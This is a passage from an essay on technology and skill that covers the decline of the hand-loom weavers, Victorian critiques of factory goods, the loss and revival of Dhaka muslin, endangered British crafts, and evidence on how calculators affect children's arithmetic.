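| Operatives, unskilled and service | 58 | 65 | 29 | 38 |
| Farmers and farm supervisors | – | – | 24 | 17 |
| Farm labourers | – | – | 29 | 14 |

Katz and Margo call the change in manufacturing "hollowing out" because the craft jobs in the middle shrank while the groups above and below them grew. Operatives, the lower group, could do fewer things than an artisan, but they had to learn to run their machines productively. Factories also still needed mechanics to install and maintain the equipment.

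Craft workers kept their share of the whole economy because manufacturing was growing, and so was construction, which employed many of them. Meanwhile, low-skilled jobs, including farm labour, fell from 57.5 to 51.8 per cent of the workforce. This fall came entirely from farm labour, which Braverman doubted should be called unskilled. But the low-skilled share also fell among workers outside farming, from about 61 per cent to 55, because white-collar jobs grew so quickly. Skilled manual workers' share of this group also fell, from about 25 per cent to 17.

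De Pleijt and Weisdorf found that the unskilled share of manual workers in England rose from about 25 per cent in 1550 to 45 per cent by 1850, according to Equitable Growth's *Blog You Should Read* (2014). Those figures exclude office and professional workers, the group that did most to raise the American average, so the English and American results don't necessarily conflict.

### The hand-loom weavers

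The hand-loom weavers of Britain show how badly workers could fare while demand for their product was growing. Machine spinning first made them prosperous, because weavers were needed to turn the cheap new yarn into cloth. Their number peaked at close to a quarter of a million between about 1810 and 1820. Allen calculates that for about twenty years from the late 1790s they earned more than building labourers.

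Hand weavers' high earnings made even a slow machine worth buying. On William Horrocks's power loom of 1803, the shuttle crossed about 35 times a minute after allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed about 65. But a factory could run the loom for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women, who earned less than the hand weavers. A new machine for starching the warp also let one woman, with an assistant, tend two looms. Allen estimates that if hand weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed about 64 crossings a minute to be worth installing, a speed loom-makers didn't reach until 1822.

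Linen weaving in Ulster supports this explanation. Power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, yet Ulster's poorly paid weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s. Manufacturers there adopted power looms in the 1850s, after the Famine had reduced the population and wages had begun to rise.

A hand weaver earned what was left of the price of the cloth after the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's share. Between 1800 and 1814 a piece of one standard cloth sold for an average of 279 pence, and the yarn in it cost about 189. Allen calculates that if the price had been 249 pence, or 11 per cent lower, with other costs unchanged, the weavers would have earned nothing extra for their skill and no more than building labourers. As power looms improved, falling prices pushed the weavers' earnings down to bare subsistence. By the middle of the century, building labourers earned three to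 four times as much.

Cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities, and Bessen (2015) points out that factory weaving jobs increased during the century even though each yard took far less labour. But most workers in the weaving mills were women on low wages. The power loom now did by itself what a male hand weaver had spent years learning to do, throwing the shuttle quickly and evenly. In a mill he would have had to start again as a beginner, for far less than he had earned in the good years.

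The new skills also took decades to pay well. Factory wages stagnated until technical skills and training had become standard across the industry, then rose sharply. Bessen argues that when technology isn't standardised, skills learned in one job are worth little to other employers, who then have no reason to offer higher wages. Weavers' wages eventually rose faster than other workers', but only in the late nineteenth century, when a hand-loom weaver who was thirty in 1820 would have been about eighty.

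## The complaint against factory goods, and crafts that disappeared

While hand-loom weavers were losing their livelihoods, some Victorian critics argued that factory goods had got worse as well. The most influential were the art critic John Ruskin and the designer and poet William Morris. Ruskin in particular distrusted regularity, which engineers had built into cotton thread and watches.

### Ruskin and Morris

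Ruskin, in *The Nature of Gothic* (1853), complained that his contemporaries wanted "one man to be always thinking, and another to be always working". He thought this harmed both men. He believed an architect should work in the mason's yard with his men, and a mill owner should be a more skilful operative than anyone in the mill.

In *A Man or a Tool*, an extract from the same chapter, Ruskin argues that an employer can't have both a thinking man and a perfect tool. Once a worker starts using his imagination, "the engine-turned precision is lost at once". (Engine turning means cutting fine repeating patterns into metal on a special lathe.) The worker's clumsiness and mistakes then show, but so does the best he can do. Ruskin also thinks "division of labour" is the wrong name: "It is not, truly speaking, the labour that is divided; but the men."

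Ruskin's complaint is mainly about what the work does to the worker, and it would apply even if factory goods were flawless. Morris said much more about the goods. He wrote in *The Revival of Handicraft* (1888) that machine production necessarily leads to "utilitarian ugliness", and he blamed this partly on buyers' ignorance. People who never see a chair being made don't know what it should look like, feel like or cost, so manufacturers can sell them a worse one.

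Morris complained of furniture covered in "idiotic sham ornament". A customer who wanted a plain piece had to pay double, because it now needed handwork. He claimed, presumably with some exaggeration, that an extra inch on the brim of a hat would cost £20 and three months' hard labour. Worst of all, he thought, most educated people had become so used to ugly things that they could no longer tell them from beautiful ones.

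Morris called machine production an evil as a condition of life, but he didn't want to abolish machines at once. He called them indispensable for now as a way to force better conditions on society. He expected a future society of equals to choose handicraft for the pleasure of it.

### Work at risk and work with a certain result

David Pye, a professor of furniture design at the Royal College of Art in London, thought this tradition had confused several questions. According to Mortise & Tenon Magazine's *Critique of 'On the Nature of Gothic'*, he wrote his book on workmanship to correct people who had stretched Ruskin's ideas too far. He avoided the word "craftsmanship" and divided work into the *workmanship of risk* and the *workmanship of certainty*.

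In the workmanship of risk, the result "is not predetermined, but depends on the judgment, dexterity and care" of the maker, according to a definition quoted by a furniture school in Rowden's *The Art of Workmanship*. In the workmanship of certainty, the result is fixed before the work begins. A joiner who saws by eye can spoil the piece with any stroke, but a jig, a guide that fixes the path of the cut, prevents most such mistakes. If a cabinet needs 50 freehand cuts and each has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, only about 60 per cent of cabinets will have no bad cuts (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

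This distinction differs from the one between handwork and machine work. Pye headed one chapter of *The nature and art of workmanship* "Is anything done by hand?" The joiner with the jig still uses a hand saw, while a potter may use an electric wheel and have to judge the shape of every bowl. Handmade work doesn't have to be rough, either. Many craftsmen accept the risk and still produce very regular work, and people admire them partly for that.

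Pye's terms also help show where skill went in the factories. Hand spinning was workmanship of risk, because the thickness of the thread depended on the spinner's skill. Arkwright's rollers made the thickness far more certain, but much of the work of building the rollers, and the machines at Waltham, was still workmanship of risk.

### Which losses can anyone measure?

Some of the complaint is testable. Morris was right that factories made standard goods cheap and unusual ones relatively expensive. He also complained that people replaced gates and fences as cheaply as possible and left the mending to the next generation. One could test that by comparing how long old and new gates lasted, but Morris gave no figures.

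Claims about beauty are harder to test. Morris wrote that he couldn't argue about machine-made ugliness with people who didn't see it, and didn't need to argue with people who did, so no observation could count against him. He may still have been right, but a reader who likes Victorian furniture has no reason to agree with him. His claim that public taste had declined is almost as hard to test, because it would require evidence of what ordinary people found beautiful before factories, as distinct from what they could afford. Some buyers of sham carving probably had grandparents who had owned no decorated furniture.

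Comparisons with the past also tend to favour old objects because people throw the bad ones away. Suppose craftsmen made 1,000 chairs in 1700, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only the best 50 survive. The average chair scored 50 when new, but the average survivor scores about 97.5. Factory chairs that average 60 will look poor beside the survivors, even though the average factory chair is better than most chairs made in 1700. Morris saw some of the replacement himself, but any old gate he saw was also a survivor.

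A fairer test compares the best old work with the best new work. John Forbes Watson did this with muslins in 1866, and the handmade Indian cloth won. Within a few generations, nobody was making cloth like the best of it.

### How villagers made Dhaka muslin

Dhaka muslin was a sheer cotton cloth from the villages around Dhaka, now the capital of Bangladesh. The Mughal emperors wore it, and it became fashionable in Europe in the late eighteenth century. It was made from a cotton plant called phuti karpas, which grew along the Meghna river. Khademul Islam (2016), in *Our Story of Dhaka Muslin*, reports that every attempt to grow the plant elsewhere failed. Its short fibres snapped in spinning machines, but skilled spinners could turn them into extremely fine thread by hand.

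Making the muslin took sixteen steps, and different villages specialised in different steps. Workers first combed the raw cotton with the jawbone of a catfish, whose tiny teeth caught the debris. Women then strummed a small bamboo bow over the pile so that the lightest fibres floated free. Only about 8 per cent of the harvest was light enough for the finest muslin. Young women spun it in the early morning and evening, often beside a river or on a moored boat, because the fibres needed damp air. A weaver could then spend months on one piece.

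Almost all of this was the workmanship of risk, yet it fits Ruskin's and Morris's ideas badly. The villages had divided the labour into very small tasks. Khademul Islam calls the work backbreaking and "mind-numbing", and writes that the Mughal state put weavers into workshops with harsh, even punitive, conditions. Morris was certain that handicraft, under the right social conditions, would produce both beauty and pleasure in work. Bengal's workers made some of the most admired cloth in the world, but there is little sign that they enjoyed the work.

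### Thread counts that are probably yarn counts

Popular articles report very high thread counts for Dhaka muslin, such as the 800 to 1,200 threads per square inch given in Smithsonian magazine's *How Modern Researchers Are Trying to Recreate a Long-Lost Fabric*. The loom equipment makes these counts hard to believe. A weaver spaces the warp threads with a reed, a comb that runs across the loom, and Khademul Islam describes muslin reeds with more than 1,000 teeth per metre, or about 25 per inch. Weavers commonly pass two threads through each gap, which would give about 50 warp threads per inch. A cloth with 800 threads per square inch, half of them in the warp, would need about 16 in each gap. Some reeds were no doubt finer, but the discrepancy is very large.

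Writers seem to have confused thread count with yarn count, which for cotton is usually the number of 840-yard lengths in a pound. A pound of 300-count yarn is therefore about 143 miles long. Matters Journal's *Reviving an Ancient Lost Fabric* states that nothing below 250 qualified as muslin and quotes Saiful Islam, who leads a private revival project, as putting the thread count of today's clothes at 40 to 60. But even the coarse British dress fabric from the 1740s that Raman examined had 115 threads per inch. As yarn counts, 40 to 60 would be normal for clothes and 250 would be a sensible minimum for muslin.

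The figure of 800 to 1,200 may be a yarn count too, or a mistake. Either way, it shouldn't be compared with Raman's measurements. Forbes Watson's test is better evidence that Dhaka muslin was exceptional.

### Why the trade collapsed

There is plenty of evidence that the East India Company, which controlled much of the trade, harmed the weavers. It pressed them to accept lower prices, and many fell into debt. It paid in advance for cloth that could take a year to make, and a weaver whose piece failed inspection had to return the money. Many Bengali children also learn a more dramatic story, that the British cut off the weavers' thumbs, but Khademul Islam calls it "largely apocryphal".

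Shahin (2026), a doctoral researcher at the University of Sheffield, also lists heavy taxation, trade bans and cheap machine-made cotton from England. When the Company closed its trading posts in Dhaka in 1819, many weavers lost their work and moved west. European tariffs also hurt exports, though the size of the British duty is uncertain. The figure is 70 to 80 per cent in a Bengali Facebook post quoted by Global Voices, but 60 to 70 per cent in the English translation.

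Machines explain only part of this. The famine of 1770 killed a quarter of the weavers in Santipur, a town in western Bengal, nine years before Crompton built his mule. The Mughal court, which had bought the finest cloth, was also losing its wealth and power. British mills still couldn't match the best Dhaka muslin in 1866, so they can't have won over its richest customers on quality. Cheap British muslin probably did the most damage in the middle of the market, among people who wanted a light white dress but didn't need the finest cloth.

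Jamdani, a patterned muslin from the same region, survived even though its weavers faced the same Company, much the same tariffs and the same competition from British mills. They could use stronger, ordinary cotton thread. Muslin-making mainly lost the spinning of extremely fine yarn from a difficult plant. Machine competition may have mattered most in spinning, because the best spinners had presumably started on coarser yarn, and once mills sold that yarn for much less, fewer girls had a reason to start.

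Phuti karpas disappeared after the decline had begun, so its loss can't have started it. Farmers most likely gave up the crop when nobody was left to spin it, although The Daily Star mentions a theory that someone destroyed the plants deliberately. Its disappearance still helped make the loss of Dhaka muslin last, because even a wealthy customer who wanted the real cloth in 1920 would have needed both a spinner and the plant. According to Shahin, some weavers who moved west took seeds with them, but the thread they got was inferior.

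So the Company's policies and the loss of wealthy customers probably did most to ruin the high end of the trade, while machine-made yarn and cloth removed much of the ordinary work. Nobody can reliably estimate each cause's share without better records of prices, orders and the number of spinners.

### The revival since 2014

Two projects have tried to bring the cloth back. Saiful Islam's team compared DNA from preserved leaves with wild plants along the Meghna and reported a 70 per cent match. A government team compared its plants with old cloth, and the botanist Monzur Hossain claimed "a 100 per cent match" in Dawn's *Dhaka trying to revive long-lost fabric meant for elite* (2022). These percentages depend on which parts of the DNA a team compares, so neither is enough to establish whether the original plant is back.

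Saiful Islam asked about 25 jamdani weavers to make a "300 thread count" sari, and only one, Al Amin, agreed. The sari took him six months in a humidity-controlled room. The thread was a blend of phuti karpas and ordinary cotton. The 300 is probably another yarn count.

The government launched its project in 2018 with a budget of 121 million taka. Utsa (2025) reports in *Muslin's revival weaves past into present* that researchers found ageing artisans who still spun coarse yarn by hand. Utsa adds that with training, many spinners have since reached yarn counts as high as 731. A pound of yarn at that count is nearly 350 miles long. The count refers to the fineness of their best thread, not the thread count of a finished cloth.

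By mid-2025 the project had trained 327 women. One of them was earning a steady income after six months of training, but Mohsina Akhter, who now trains others, needed two to three years to master the technique. In Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh revives forgotten fabric 'muslin'*, she said of her own work, "I don't know how I did it," which is a good description of tacit knowledge. East India Company officials had recorded the old process in detail, yet Ayub Ali, who directs the government project, told reporters that nobody knew how to make the cloth. Written instructions can cover things like keeping the air damp, but they can't easily convey how the thread feels just before it breaks.

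The first phase produced 58 pieces, including 27 saris, some of them unfinished. They are for research and exhibition, not for sale. Global Voices put the cost of an early sari at 360,000 taka (about $4,245), or about 650 days' pay for a spinner earning the 550 taka a day that Utsa reports. Some artisans left for garment factories when the project's funding lapsed. *A Lullaby of Looms* (Dhaka Tribune, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the workshop's staff were still planning to transfer production to private firms.

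During that visit a whole cloth passed through a finger ring, the traditional demonstration of fine muslin. This shows that the cloth is thin and light, but not that it equals the old muslin. A more convincing test would be to take apart a new piece and a museum piece and compare their threads, as Forbes Watson did with the muslins of his day. The revival has so far recovered much of the spinning skill, but the trade cannot yet support itself financially.

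### British crafts at risk

Heritage Crafts, a British charity, has published a Red List of Endangered Crafts since 2017. It counts a craft as viable if enough people practise it to teach the next generation. The charity assessed 285 crafts for the 2025 edition, according to *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions*.

| Status in 2025 | Crafts |
|---|---:|
| Viable | 115 |
| Endangered | 93 |
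| Critically endangered | 72 |
| Extinct in the UK | 5 |

About 58 per cent of the crafts are endangered or critically endangered, up from about 56 per cent in 2023. The number rose from 146 to 165 between 2023 and 2025, according to IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025), but the charity also assessed more crafts in 2025. The classification depends partly on judgement, such as how practitioners see the future of their market. It measures whether people are passing on a skill, not whether the goods in British shops are better or worse.

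The five extinct crafts are gold beating, hand-stitched cricket ball making, lacrosse stick making, mouth-blown sheet glass making, and mould and deckle making, which produces the frames that papermakers use. Heritage Crafts' *Categories of risk* includes only crafts that died out in the past generation, so these five are a small fraction of the crafts Britain has lost. "Extinct" also refers only to Britain. Gold beating suffered from cheaper imports, mostly from China, according to the BBC's *Some skills risk becoming extinct in UK, charity warns*. Machines were therefore not necessarily to blame for its loss, and people elsewhere may still have the skill.

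Some of the crafts on the critically endangered list use machines, which would have surprised Ruskin. They include frame knitting, which is done on a knitting machine, and engine-turned engraving, which he used as an image of lifeless precision. Both take skill to do well, and newer machines have made that skill rare.

A craft can be close to extinction while its products are as good as ever. Suppose a hypothetical village has forty spinners, one of each age from 15 to 54, who all retire at 55. If the village stops teaching girls to spin in 1820, thirty experienced spinners are still at work in 1830, and a buyer may notice nothing wrong. By 1860 they have all retired and the village has no working spinners, even though none of them forgot how to spin. The skill of spinning thread for the finest muslin probably disappeared sooner, because spinners needed young eyes to see the thread.

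A lost craft is easier to recover when a related one is still practised. NSEAD's *craft skills* reports that two new makers have revived sieve and riddle making, which was listed as extinct in 2017. The glassblower Elliot Walker is trying to revive mouth-blown flat glass with money from Heritage Crafts. He already knows how to handle molten glass, just as the jamdani weavers already knew how to handle a delicate warp.

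## Calculators and the understanding of arithmetic

Hand spinning of the finest muslin thread died out as young people stopped learning it. When pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, many teachers worried that the same would happen to arithmetic. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) reports that a basic calculator cost nearly $50 in 1974, but that almost every home had one within a few years. Schools could still decide whether to allow calculators in lessons, so researchers could test their effects by experiment, which historians of spinning can't do.

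### What a calculator leaves to its user

To work out 6.5 × 0.05 on paper, a person multiplies 65 by 5 to get 325, then counts decimal places to get 0.325. A calculator does those steps. The user still has to decide that multiplication is the right operation, press the right keys and judge whether the answer makes sense.

That sum comes from the work of "Tom", a partner in an accounting firm, whose use of mathematics was the subject of a doctoral thesis. Hodgen (2013), in *Educational Standards over time*, describes how Tom tried to work out how much of a company's 6.5 billion debt its lenders might have to write off. Tom wrote an equation setting the yearly cost of the debt the company would keep, one-ninetieth of it plus 5 per cent interest, equal to 350 million. He guessed that the company could keep about half the debt, but his calculator gave a yearly cost of only 199 million. Surprised,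 he concluded that the lenders might have to write off only 25 per cent.

Tom wrote only the equation on paper. He made rough estimates in his head and left most of the exact sums to the calculator. Solving the equation would have given a write-off of about 12 per cent, so his second guess was still too high. But he was moving in the right direction because he had expected a particular answer and noticed when he got 199 instead.

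People disagreed about whether children could learn to do this without first practising the steps by hand. Long practice with written sums may give a child a feel for the size of numbers, but a child can also learn column multiplication by rote without knowing why it works. Foxman and Duffin, in *Who is being sensible about calculators?*, describe two English articles from the late 1970s that argued for more mental arithmetic and much less teaching of standard written methods. One cited a study in which 11-year-olds did more than half of their calculations by other methods. If children were already avoiding the standard written methods, the calculator might replace something they hardly used.

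### Experiments in classrooms

In a typical American experiment, one or more classes used calculators in mathematics lessons while others did not, and then both groups took a test. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an early review of 34 such studies, found evidence of gains in computation, especially when pupils could use calculators in the test, but little evidence of better understanding of concepts.

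In *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), Hembree pooled 79 reports containing 529 measured effects. He found that using calculators alongside traditional lessons improved the average student's paper-and-pencil skills in every grade except Grade 4 (ages nine to ten in the United States). He published the results with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. Ellington updated their work in her dissertation and then in a 2003 article covering 54 studies.

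*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) compares the two meta-analyses for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that reviews evidence on teaching. The table gives the main effect sizes. A positive number means the pupils who had used calculators in lessons did better.

| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---:|---:|
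| Calculation, tested without calculators | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, tested with calculators | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 | 0.20 |

An effect size of 0.14 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile, and one of 0.64 to about the 74th. Ellington's figures for calculation cover only computation. On her broader measure, operational skills, the effect was 0.17 without calculators and 0.32 with them. The older figure for problem solving leaves out Grades 4 and 7.

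Tests taken with a calculator measure the quality of the work that pupil and machine produce together, while tests taken without one measure what the pupil has learned. The same distinction matters in experiments on AI tutoring. Results on the tests without calculators range from no effect to a small gain, which is mildly reassuring.

However, the pupils in these experiments usually had ordinary lessons as well. The results therefore show that adding calculators to traditional teaching did little harm on average, but not what would happen if children used calculators instead of learning to calculate. In 1979, the American researcher Marilyn Suydam had similarly concluded that calculators didn't harm calculation skills if pupils learned the basics first.

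Most of the studies in Ellington's article also tested pupils immediately after the lessons. In her dissertation she found only four estimates of how well pupils retained their operational skills when tested later without calculators. They averaged −0.14, with a margin of error from −0.39 to 0.11, which could mean a moderate loss, no loss or a slight gain. She found no usable data on pupils' ability to estimate, which is a serious gap because estimating is the main way to catch a wrong answer on the display.

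The two meta-analyses also differ on weaker pupils. Ellington's dissertation reports that low-ability students in all grades improved at paper-and-pencil work after using calculators. Hembree and Dessart's estimate for low attainers was −0.11, which was not statistically significant. It would be hard to predict from this evidence how calculators will affect a teacher's struggling pupils.

### Younger children and different ways of teaching

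The effect in Grade 4, based on only seven results, was −0.15, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 44th percentile. If calculators had no effect in any of the thirteen grades from kindergarten to Grade 12, and researchers tested each grade separately at the usual 5 per cent level, there would be about a 49 per cent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49). The Grade 4 result could therefore be due to chance, or it could be real, perhaps because children of that age are still learning written methods for larger numbers and lose practice they need.

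International data give the second explanation some support. Hodgen and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2007 round of TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science. Children in Year 5, the English equivalent of Grade 4, scored lower in countries that allowed free calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it. Year 9 pupils, aged 13 or 14, scored higher in countries that allowed free use than in countries that banned it. But countries that ban calculators in primary school may also teach arithmetic differently, so the survey can't isolate the calculator's effect.

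A British study that followed primary pupils for five years found lower attainment both among those who used calculators on most days and among those who hardly ever used them. Based on such mixed results, the 2018 review advised that primary pupils should not use calculators every day, but that secondary pupils should have more frequent and unrestricted access. The reviewers rated the evidence on calculators as strong, which seems fair for the immediate effects of using them in lessons but too generous for effects that take years to appear.

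The most ambitious English experiment with calculators was the Calculator-Aware Number project, which began in 1986. Children could explore with calculators from the age of six and did not learn the standard written methods. Their teachers encouraged them to calculate mentally by breaking numbers up, for example by working out 4 × 27 as 4 × 20 plus 4 × 7. Teachers also expected them to decide for themselves when a calculator was worth using.

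Kenneth Ruthven later compared pupils from schools that had taken part with pupils from similar schools that hadn't. The project pupils understood arithmetic better and did it more fluently. They also used mental methods more often and calculators less often. In the other schools, daily quick-fire questions had given pupils the idea that mental calculation was "something to be done quickly or abandoned".

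This result shows that early calculator use is compatible with strong mental arithmetic, contrary to what critics of calculators would expect. But the schools had agreed to take part, and their teachers received support and changed how they taught almost everything about number. Foxman and Duffin warn that other schools could not get the same results just by reading the research. Duffin had evaluated the project, so she had no obvious reason to play down its success. Foxman and Duffin describe two approaches that had worked. Schools could teach mental arithmetic before allowing calculators, or develop mental arithmetic and calculator use together, as the project did. Britain had not tried either approach on a large scale.

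### How many people notice a wrong answer?

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested how American college students responded to wrong answers from a calculator, which the classroom experiments had mostly not examined. The students thought they were trying out a tutoring program. In the first experiment, 120 students used an on-screen calculator programmed to add 15 per cent to the answers to two of six problems, and another 120 used one that worked properly.

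One of the rigged problems was 6,766 ÷ 12, for which the calculator showed 648. A rough check rules this out because 12 × 600 is 7,200, which is more than 6,766, so the answer must be below 600.

The researchers counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation, or if they ignored the display and gave the right answer. In the second experiment, with 120 new students, the researchers raised the error to 120 per cent and added two problems with different kinds of mistake. The table shows how many of the students who used the calculator for each problem became suspicious.

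| Error | Problem | Correct answer | Display | Users who became suspicious |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% added | 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 15% added | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 120% added | 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 120% added | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| Wrong sign | −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 3 added | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

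At the end of the first experiment, only four of the 120 students with a rigged calculator reported suspecting it. After the second, 47 of 120 did, but about three-quarters of users had still accepted that half of 0.9 was 3.45.

Students with better mathematical knowledge were more likely to spot the errors but no less likely to use the calculator. Familiar situations also helped students spot errors when the errors were large. Half of the students in the second experiment saw the subtraction as a question about a grandmother's age, which made an answer of 114 easier to doubt. In a third experiment, the researchers offered the best performers a chance to win a gift card. Students scored better on the mathematics questions but became no more suspicious of the calculator.

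These results show a good deal of automation bias, but some of the students' trust was reasonable. Real calculators almost never get a sum wrong, so a student who had doubts may have assumed that the calculator was right. In everyday use, a wrong answer usually comes from pressing the wrong key or choosing the wrong operation. Such answers look just as convincing as the wrong ones in the experiment, so being able to notice them still matters.

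LaCour and colleagues didn't test anyone who had grown up without calculators. Students in 1960 may have accepted equally silly answers when they did sums on paper. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can now run a controlled experiment to test whether calculators have caused a general decline in mathematical ability, because almost everyone uses them.

Another question in the second experiment depended on choosing the right steps, and this time the calculator gave correct results. The students had to simplify −5.25². By convention, the square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is about −27.56. Only seven of the 120 students got it right. Most entered 5.25 × 5.25 correctly but then gave a positive answer because they thought the two minus signs cancelled out.

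Similar mistakes can be dangerous in nursing. If a patient needs 500 mg of a drug and each tablet contains 250 mg, the nurse should divide 500 by 250 and give two tablets. A nurse who divides 250 by 500 instead will get half a tablet, even though the calculator does the division correctly. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a review of research on how students learn these calculations, describes three studies of calculator use. In one, calculator use was associated with fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. In another, which assigned calculators at random, students who had them did slightly better overall but no better on conceptual problems. The third found no significant difference. Together, the studies give little reason to think that a calculator makes up for not understanding the problem, and only weak evidence that it makes conceptual errors more common.

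### The same tests in 1976 and 2009

Experiments that last a few months can't show what happens when a generation grows up with calculators. But in 2008 and 2009, researchers in England gave about 7,000 pupils the same tests of algebra, ratio and number that pupils aged 11 to 14 had taken in 1976 and 1977, when few schools used calculators.

The tests suit the question because they avoided long calculations and were designed to show how children thought. Many ratio problems require a child to see that a quantity must be multiplied. Suppose a picture 2 cm wide and 3 cm tall is enlarged until it is 4 cm wide. A child who thinks only about adding will say the new height is 5 cm, because the width grew by 2 cm. The right answer is 6 cm, because the width doubled. A calculator can do either calculation, but the child has to know which one the problem requires.

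The first results suggested that little had changed. Tes' *Hit and myth* described Year 9 performance as "broadly similar" to that of thirty years before, with pupils' better understanding of decimals offsetting their worse understanding of fractions. The Independent quoted the researchers' conclusion that there was no evidence of significant improvement or deterioration. But the pupils tested in 2008 had slightly higher attainment than the national average, which could have hidden a small decline. The proportion with very low scores had already risen.

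*Lower secondary school students' knowledge of fractions* (Hodgen, Küchemann and colleagues, 2009) reports how pupils did on individual questions in 1977 and 2008. At age 14, the share who could read a decimal from a number line rose from 50 to 83 per cent. The share who could say how many numbers lie between 0.41 and 0.42 (infinitely many) rose only from 21 to 23 per cent. When the question was about fractions between a quarter and a half, the share fell from 15 to 6 per cent.

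Calculators may have helped pupils with the first question, because they often display decimals. The researchers instead attributed the improvement to primary schools using number lines much more, and also noted that decimals had become more common in general. Pupils had become much better at reading decimals, but not much better at a question that required them to think about what decimals are.

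The results for ratio were worse than the early reports had suggested once the 2009 pupils were included. Hodgen sorted 14-year-olds into five levels, from 0 to 4. The share in the lowest two levels rose from 56 per cent in 1976 to 66 per cent in 2008–09. The share at level 0 more than doubled, from 7 to 16 per cent, while the share at the top two levels fell from 21 to 18 per cent.

The ratio figures come from 767 pupils in the 1970s and 1,595 in the later survey. If these had been simple random samples, chance would very rarely produce a difference of 10 percentage points, but it could easily produce one of 3. The real margins of error are wider because pupils in the same school tend to resemble one another. The growth in the share of very weak pupils is therefore much better established than the decline at the top.

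Among the other topics, algebra and fractions showed no improvement, while pupils in the middle of the range understood decimals slightly better. In every topic, the proportion of very high scorers fell and the proportion of very low scorers rose. In *Are today's pupils worse at maths than those of the 1970s?*, Full Fact warned against judging pupils' mathematics as a whole by the ratio results. Jeremy Hodgen, Robert Coe, Margaret Brown and Dietmar Küchemann published the full analysis in 2024. According to the University of Nottingham (2024), it suggests that attainment has fallen since the 1970s in some key aspects of algebra and multiplicative reasoning, which includes ratio.

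Exam results were much more encouraging. The share of pupils getting at least a C in the main exam at 16 rose from 23 per cent in the early 1980s to 58 per cent in 2012. This was partly because the exams became easier to pass, according to research by Coe that Hodgen cites. Anyone judging the effect of calculators by grades would have concluded that pupils now understood far more mathematics.

### Did calculators cause the decline?

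The comparison can't settle this, because many other things changed that could have lowered scores even without calculators. England introduced a national curriculum in the late 1980s, and schools put more emphasis on decimals and less on fractions. Hodgen thought English textbooks had got worse since the 1970s. He also told a conference, according to Tes' *What a difference 30 years make*, that schools gave pupils too little time to develop their understanding.

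Unchanged scores would not have shown that calculators were harmless either. If calculators had lowered the average score by 5 points while better teaching raised it by 5, the average would have stayed the same.

The timing of calculator use provides a little more evidence. Foxman and Duffin point out that English pupils were already weak at number in an international study in 1981, before calculators were generally available in schools. Between 1982 and 1987, calculators became much more available, and number scores fell while scores in some other topics, such as probability, rose. Calculators may have contributed to the fall, but primary teachers remained reluctant to use them in class, so many children probably had little chance to become dependent on them there.

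Within England, children who scored well on number tended to have more experience with calculators. This doesn't show that calculators helped them, because richer families may have been more likely to own one. Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. In a 1991 survey, Korea and Switzerland did very well and kept calculators out of classrooms until quite late in secondary school, while England and the United States allowed them freely and scored poorly on number. But France and the former Soviet Union also scored well without banning calculators.

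The evidence seems to rule out that ordinary classroom use of calculators quickly destroys children's ability to calculate. It doesn't rule out a smaller, slower effect, especially on children who use calculators heavily before they understand what multiplication and division do. The effect on those children would be hard to detect in a national average, and their problem would be more a failure to learn arithmetic in the first place ("never-skilling") than forgetting it.

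### England's calculator ban

The English government restricted calculators in tests without waiting for a clearer answer. By 1997 it had withdrawn them from some papers in national tests and examinations, and from 2014 it removed them from all the national mathematics tests for 11-year-olds. Ministers wanted children to be confident with mental and written methods before relying on a machine.

The Grade 4 result and the 2007 TIMSS data give this policy some support, but the Calculator-Aware Number project and the British study of primary pupils suggest that children can benefit from some calculator use if teachers plan it well. Teachers can still use calculators in lessons when the test excludes them, but busy teachers have less reason to spend time on them. Such a test also can't show whether pupils know when to use a calculator or can spot a wrong answer on the display.

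England's later results are very weak evidence about the ban's effect. Stripp (2024), in *How student attainment in maths has weathered the COVID storm*, reports that Year 5 scores in TIMSS rose significantly in 2019. Scores were stable among the Year 9 pupils, whom the ban had directly affected because they took the calculator-free tests in 2016. The Year 5 rise isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because the previous survey, in 2015, also took place after the ban had begun.

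Younger pupils had also been improving for a long time. England's TIMSS score for Year 5 had climbed from 484 in 1995 to 542 by the time Hodgen gave his talk in 2013, when 11-year-olds could still use calculators in one of their test papers. Researchers can't measure the ban's effect by comparing national test scores from before and after it, because removing calculators changed what the tests measured. The government also introduced a new curriculum in 2014, and the ban applied to all state schools at once. If some areas had kept calculators in the tests for a few more years, researchers could have compared their pupils with those elsewhere, preferably on a separate test that included estimation.

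## Word processors, spell-checkers and writing

Early word processors took over copying but not composing, whereas a calculator works out the answer to a sum. A typist who wanted to move a paragraph from page 5 to page 2 had to retype four pages and could make new mistakes on any of them. On a word processor, the move took a few seconds and didn't change any other text. Correcting a spelling, cutting a sentence or printing a fresh copy became just as easy.

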